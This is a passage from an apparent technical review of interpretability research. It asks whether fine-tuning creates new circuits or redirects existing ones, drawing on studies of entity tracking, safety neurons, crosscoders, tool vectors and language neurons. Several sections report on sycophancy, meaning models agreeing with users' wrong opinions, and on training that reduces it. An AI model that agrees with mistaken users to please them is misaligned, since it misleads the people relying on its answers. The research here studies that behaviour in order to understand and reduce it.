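Interventions showed little separation between the mechanisms. Of 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding ones, and none mattered specifically for either of those two. Removing the most important heads for the warm character together produced less than 5 per cent of the effect of disabling the whole layer. Adding eight directions to the model's neutral state reproduced 98 per cent of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86 per cent of the shift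 towards warmth and 40 per cent of the shift towards conflict avoidance, but removing such directions had less than 7 per cent of the effect of disabling the layer. Jain and colleagues therefore conclude that all three rely largely on the same heads. The difference between a user naming an alternative answer and only expressing doubt is better established, because Chen and colleagues found different heads for the two cases by patching them.

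## Does fine-tuning build new circuits or redirect old ones?

Many of the heads and directions that researchers have linked to sycophancy, refusal and tool use come from instruction-tuned models. Studying such a model alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning created these mechanisms or used what the base model already had.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model in the Sydney example to answer "Canberra". The training may have *redirected* an existing circuit, so that an early head still carries the user's opinion but later layers respond to it less. Or it may have *built* a new circuit, in which components that previously didn't affect the answer now compare the user's opinion with the facts. Fine-tuning rarely adds heads or neurons to a model, so a new circuit is usually made of existing components whose function has changed. Training can also do something in between, such as bringing more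 of the model's existing heads into an old circuit.

Researchers compare models before and after training in four main ways. They run the same search on both, patch activations from one into the other, rank neurons by how much they changed, or train one dictionary of features on both.

### Running the same search on both models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of which object is where. Each prompt placed objects in seven boxes and ended with words such as "Box F contains the". The team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, a base model, and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of it, two made by other developers and one, FLoat-7B, that the team trained. In each test, they kept all the MLP layers running and replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages.

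| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small additions to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored at most 1 per cent. The original circuit was therefore still present after fine-tuning, and in the two arithmetic models it scored higher than the whole of Llama-7B. But it accounted for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B had gained. A new search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72, and the added heads played the same kinds of roles as the original ones. This is good evidence that fine-tuning kept the method and added more heads to carry it out.

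Searches of two models can give different results even if training changed nothing, because searches of a single model vary too. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model to make its answers in other languages more like its English ones, and selected language neurons by their activity before and after training. Of the neurons specific to one language, 95.6 per cent were the same. Changing the set of mathematics problems without any training gave an overlap of only 80.7 per cent. For neurons shared by several languages, the two figures were almost equal (92.1 and 92.3 per cent).

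Training still changed how many neurons fell into each group. After training on Chinese and German, each of those languages had on average 37 fewer neurons of its own and 232 more that it shared with other languages. The other languages changed in nearly the same way, and average accuracy across ten languages rose from 57.8 to 63.6 per cent. The languages may have come to share more of the computation, but the method counts a neuron for a language when it is active often enough, so a small change in activity could move a neuron into another group without changing what it does.

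### Patching one model's activations into the other

Prakash and colleagues also introduced *cross-model activation patching*, in which they ran two models on the same prompt and copied the output of selected heads from one into the other. This can work because fine-tuned models inherit most of their internal directions from the base model. If a patch fails, however, the two models may represent the same information differently.

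Copying outputs into Llama-7B from the Goat-7B heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's accuracy. Copying outputs from the heads that pass along the object's position also helped considerably. Prakash and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the handling of position. Because a late head's output also reflects what earlier components did, the first result shows that the improvement passes through the name-fetching heads but doesn't show whether training changed them. Researchers could test this by giving both versions of a head the same input and comparing the outputs.

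*Representational Inertia* (2026) patches in the other direction, copying a base model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and reports that this can reverse the fine-tuned behaviour. This suggests that the later layers still respond to the base model's activations much as they did before fine-tuning. A reversal is weaker evidence of this near the end of the network, because the copied activations there already contain most of the base model's answer.

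Patching can also show why a model lost an ability. Developers often make vision-language models by connecting an image encoder to an existing text model and training the combination. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 such models factual questions about things the models had correctly identified in pictures. Eleven did worse than the corresponding text model given the thing's name in words. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19 per cent of questions correctly, and its text model 30 per cent.

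In three LLaVA models, probes could reliably identify the object only from the middle or late layers. That is too late for the early MLP layers to use the information, and the text models rely on those layers to recall facts about a named subject. The team therefore took questions that only the text model had answered correctly and copied its early MLP outputs for the name into the vision-language model. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

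The later layers of these models can evidently still use recalled facts when given them. But the patch supplied the result of the text model's recall, so it can't show that the vision-language model's own early MLPs still work. Letting the models reason in writing is a better test, because a model that has written down the name can process it as text. This raised Pixtral-Large's score from 56 to 71 per cent, one point below its text model's. It didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the original recall route may survive training in only some models.

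### Ranking neurons by how much they changed

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind safer answers. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them again to prefer harmless replies. Both versions of each model processed the same text, and the team gave each neuron a *change score*:

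change score = √(average of (a after − a before)²)

Here a is the neuron's activation on a token of the reply. The team selected the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 2.9 and 5.7 per cent of the total. As the less safe version wrote replies, they replaced these neurons' activations at every token with those from the safer version. Another model graded the harm in each reply, giving safer replies lower grades.

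In Llama-2-7B the average score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, while the safer version scored −11.8. The share of the improvement that the neurons carried over was

(−2.4 − (−12.0)) / (−2.4 − (−11.8)) = 9.6 / 9.4 = 1.02

The same calculation gives 0.97 for Mistral and 0.81 for Gemma. Random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Patching the original base models instead gave a share of only 0.63 to 0.67, so part of the improvement relied on changes that instruction training had made elsewhere.

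These neurons can transfer safer behaviour as a group, but some of them may not help to cause it. A neuron's activation can change a lot without affecting later layers, and a part that hasn't changed can become important because later layers have learned to respond to it. If training had redirected the early head in the Sydney example, that head would carry the same opinion before and after training, and a ranking by change would put it near the bottom. Such a ranking is therefore poor at finding old components that training has redirected.

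Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety neurons already exist in base models and that training uses them. Their experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because the training method could only multiply each MLP activation by a learned factor. It could not give a neuron a new output vector or a new pattern to respond to. They chose this method to keep each neuron's meaning fixed, and acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights instead.

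Later work tests neurons one at a time. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a probe to select about 1,000 candidate neurons, then sets each one to its average activation and measures the change in refusal. A candidate passes only if its effect stands out from the effects of 300 control neurons. The study then repeats the search to find backup neurons. These tests give better evidence about individual neurons than a change score does, but they don't show what the neurons did before safety training.

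### One dictionary of features for two models

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. It processes the same text in both and describes their states with one list of feature activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, but with a separate vector for each feature in each model:

base state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

tuned state ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

If b₁ is close to zero and c₁ is not, the first feature seems to exist only in the tuned model. Researchers don't have to choose a behaviour in advance, so a crosscoder can reveal changes that nobody was looking for.

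Some of these apparent changes come from the crosscoder itself. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens. One is *complete shrinkage*. The standard crosscoder pays a penalty for long feature vectors, to keep its descriptions simple. Suppose a feature is active with f = 1 and has a true strength s in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses a length x that minimises

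(s − x)² + 0.5x

The best choice is x = s − 0.25, or zero if s is below 0.25. A feature with strength 2 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model would get lengths of 1.75 and 0, so it would look new even though the base model had a weak version of it.

The other artefact is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder describes one concept with different features in the two models. In the study, some pairs of "chat-only" and "base-only" features pointed in exactly the same direction. The standard crosscoder reported 3,176 chat-only features, many of which showed signs of one artefact or the other. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length, largely avoided both.

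Newer crosscoder designs reserve some features for each model from the start. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this to compare models with different architectures. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also uses the reserved features to describe the difference between the two models' activations. The researchers tested it on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, where they knew what the training had changed. It found a feature for the trained behaviour in all ten, and steering confirmed each one. Three earlier versions succeeded on four to six of the ten.

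Steering shows that such a feature can control the behaviour, but leaves open whether the model relies on it. A crosscoder can also miss redirection if researchers train it on the wrong layer. At the layer where the early head writes the user's opinion, the feature for that opinion would look the same in both models, and a difference would appear only after later layers had processed it.

### Training that reduces sycophancy

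Pandey found that many of the attention heads most important for sycophancy are also among the most important for judging statements, and asked whether training removes those heads. One comparison was between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same base model but different post-training.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
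| Heads in the top 72 for both tasks | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Pandey concludes that post-training masked the circuit but left it in place. However, Meta changed its post-training as a whole, so the comparison between the two models isn't controlled and can't show which change reduced sycophancy. The counts of 57 and 51 compare two tasks within each model, so they don't show that the same heads were shared in both models or that those heads had the same function.

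The ablation result is more informative. Removing the direction raised the log-odds of agreement by about 0.4 in Llama-3.1 and 2.5 in Llama-3.3, so the larger effect isn't only because agreement had more room to rise in Llama-3.3. Llama-3.3 seems to depend more on this direction to avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. That fits redirection, but "masked" is a misleading word for a signal that has gained influence. The direction can't explain the whole improvement, since Llama-3.3 without it still agreed less often than the unmodified Llama-3.1. Part of the difference could also come from where each model's coordinate along the direction normally lies, because removing a direction is not a neutral change.

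Pandey found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral trained on preferences between replies. The correlation between the two rankings of heads was 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr, although Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic. So the overlap between rankings barely changed whether sycophancy fell or rose sharply. The behaviour must depend on something other than this overlap, but the overlap may also be too crude to detect changes in the circuit.

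In a controlled experiment, Pandey fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, each on 1,000 pairs of replies. The preferred reply corrected a mistaken user or agreed with one who was right. A *sham* version used the same prompts but picked the preferred reply at random. Before and after fine-tuning, Pandey trained a probe to tell wrong opinions from right ones and tested it on true and false statements, where chance is a score of 0.5.

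| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions, before and after | 28% and 2% | 52% and 28% |
| Probe score before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score after training against sycophancy | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

The changes in the probe score were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The sham training shows that training on these prompts has little effect on the probe when the preferences contain nothing to learn. But the probe measures only what can be read out of the model, so an unchanged score is not evidence of how the model used the error signal. The training also adjusted only small additions to two weight matrices in each attention layer, which left little room to build anything new.

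Removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral widened the gap between its responses to true and false statements by 11 per cent before the model was trained against sycophancy, but narrowed the gap by 18 per cent afterwards. The probe had missed this change in the signal's effect because the signal remained equally readable, as we would expect if fine-tuning redirected an existing circuit.

### Signals and neurons that carry over

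Tool vectors, the average states that indicate which tool a request needs, also survive instruction tuning. Wu and colleagues built them separately in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, then used each version's vectors to identify the needed tool from the other's states. In the middle layers, the vectors kept 78–93 per cent of their accuracy. The base model often failed to write the right call even when the right tool could be identified from its state, and starting the answer in the correct format didn't help.

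This would make sense if fine-tuning had taught the model to act on information it already had. But tool vectors may mostly represent the subject of a request, which is useful to a base model for other purposes. Steering the tuned model with vectors from the base model would test whether both models also use the information in the same way.

Le and Li ran a causal test of this kind on language neurons. They used CRANE, their relevance-based method, to select neurons in the base version of LLaMA2-7B, then zeroed the same neurons in the chat version. The table shows how far accuracy fell on multiple-choice questions.

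| Neurons set to zero | Test language | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 11.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Vietnamese | Vietnamese | 14.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Vietnamese | English | 10.6 points | 2.9 points |

Chat training left the Vietnamese neurons important for Vietnamese but made them much less important for English. The English neurons lost most of their effect. Both declines may have happened because training made other neurons able to perform the same function.

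The results for written answers are less clear. In the chat model, zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the average grade for Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 4.9 out of 10, but zeroing the English neurons lowered it to 3.2. Le and Li did not report results for zeroing random neurons in the chat model, so some of this damage may have little to do with language.

### How strong is the case for redirection?

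Most studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning suggest that it reuses existing circuits. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training tunes a mechanism the pretrained model already uses to route cues to its answer. It also cites studies in which fine-tuning made only small changes on top of existing abilities, or bypassed an old ability without removing it. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that base models also contain late-layer neurons that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but that these neurons don't make the model refuse.

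But the choice of experiments favours this result. Researchers usually study tasks that the base model can already do to some extent, and they often use training methods that change few weights. FLoat-7B addresses the second concern, because its developers trained all the weights and its old circuit survived about as well as Goat-7B's. But Llama-7B, the base model, could already track entities two-thirds of the time. Training that teaches a model something it can't do at all might have to build more new circuitry.

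The evidence that fine-tuning builds new circuits is weaker. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) predicts the circuit Mistral-7B will have for the name task after fine-tuning. The predicted circuit has more intermediate components than the one before fine-tuning, and the study describes the extra mechanisms as absent from the base model. However, this circuit is only a prediction, and the added components may already have been doing similar work elsewhere, as the added heads in Goat-7B might have been.

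The kind of training seems to matter too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. At their best performance on a new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated the new behaviour in a small group of heads that became necessary and sufficient for it, which looks more like building a new circuit. Reinforcement learning spread the change over many heads.

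So far, redirection and recruitment explain more of the results than construction does, at least for abilities the base model partly has. A better test would combine parts of the original and fine-tuned models. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses *grafting*, which moves a small set of the weights changed by fine-tuning into the original model. For the model that learned to answer "Canberra", researchers could split the network just after the layer where an error signal appears and join the early layers of one version to the later layers of the other.

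| Early layers | Later layers | If training redirected an old signal | If training built a new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Tuned | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
| Tuned | Base | "Sydney" | "Sydney", unless the old later layers already respond to such a signal |

Researchers would need to try several dividing points, graft random sets of weights of the same size, and check that each hybrid still predicts ordinary text well. They should also include a behaviour that no prompt can produce in the base model, and train all the weights. They could also disable the old circuit before training and keep it disabled. If the model then learned the behaviour just as quickly, the old circuit would be a convenient but unnecessary starting point for training.
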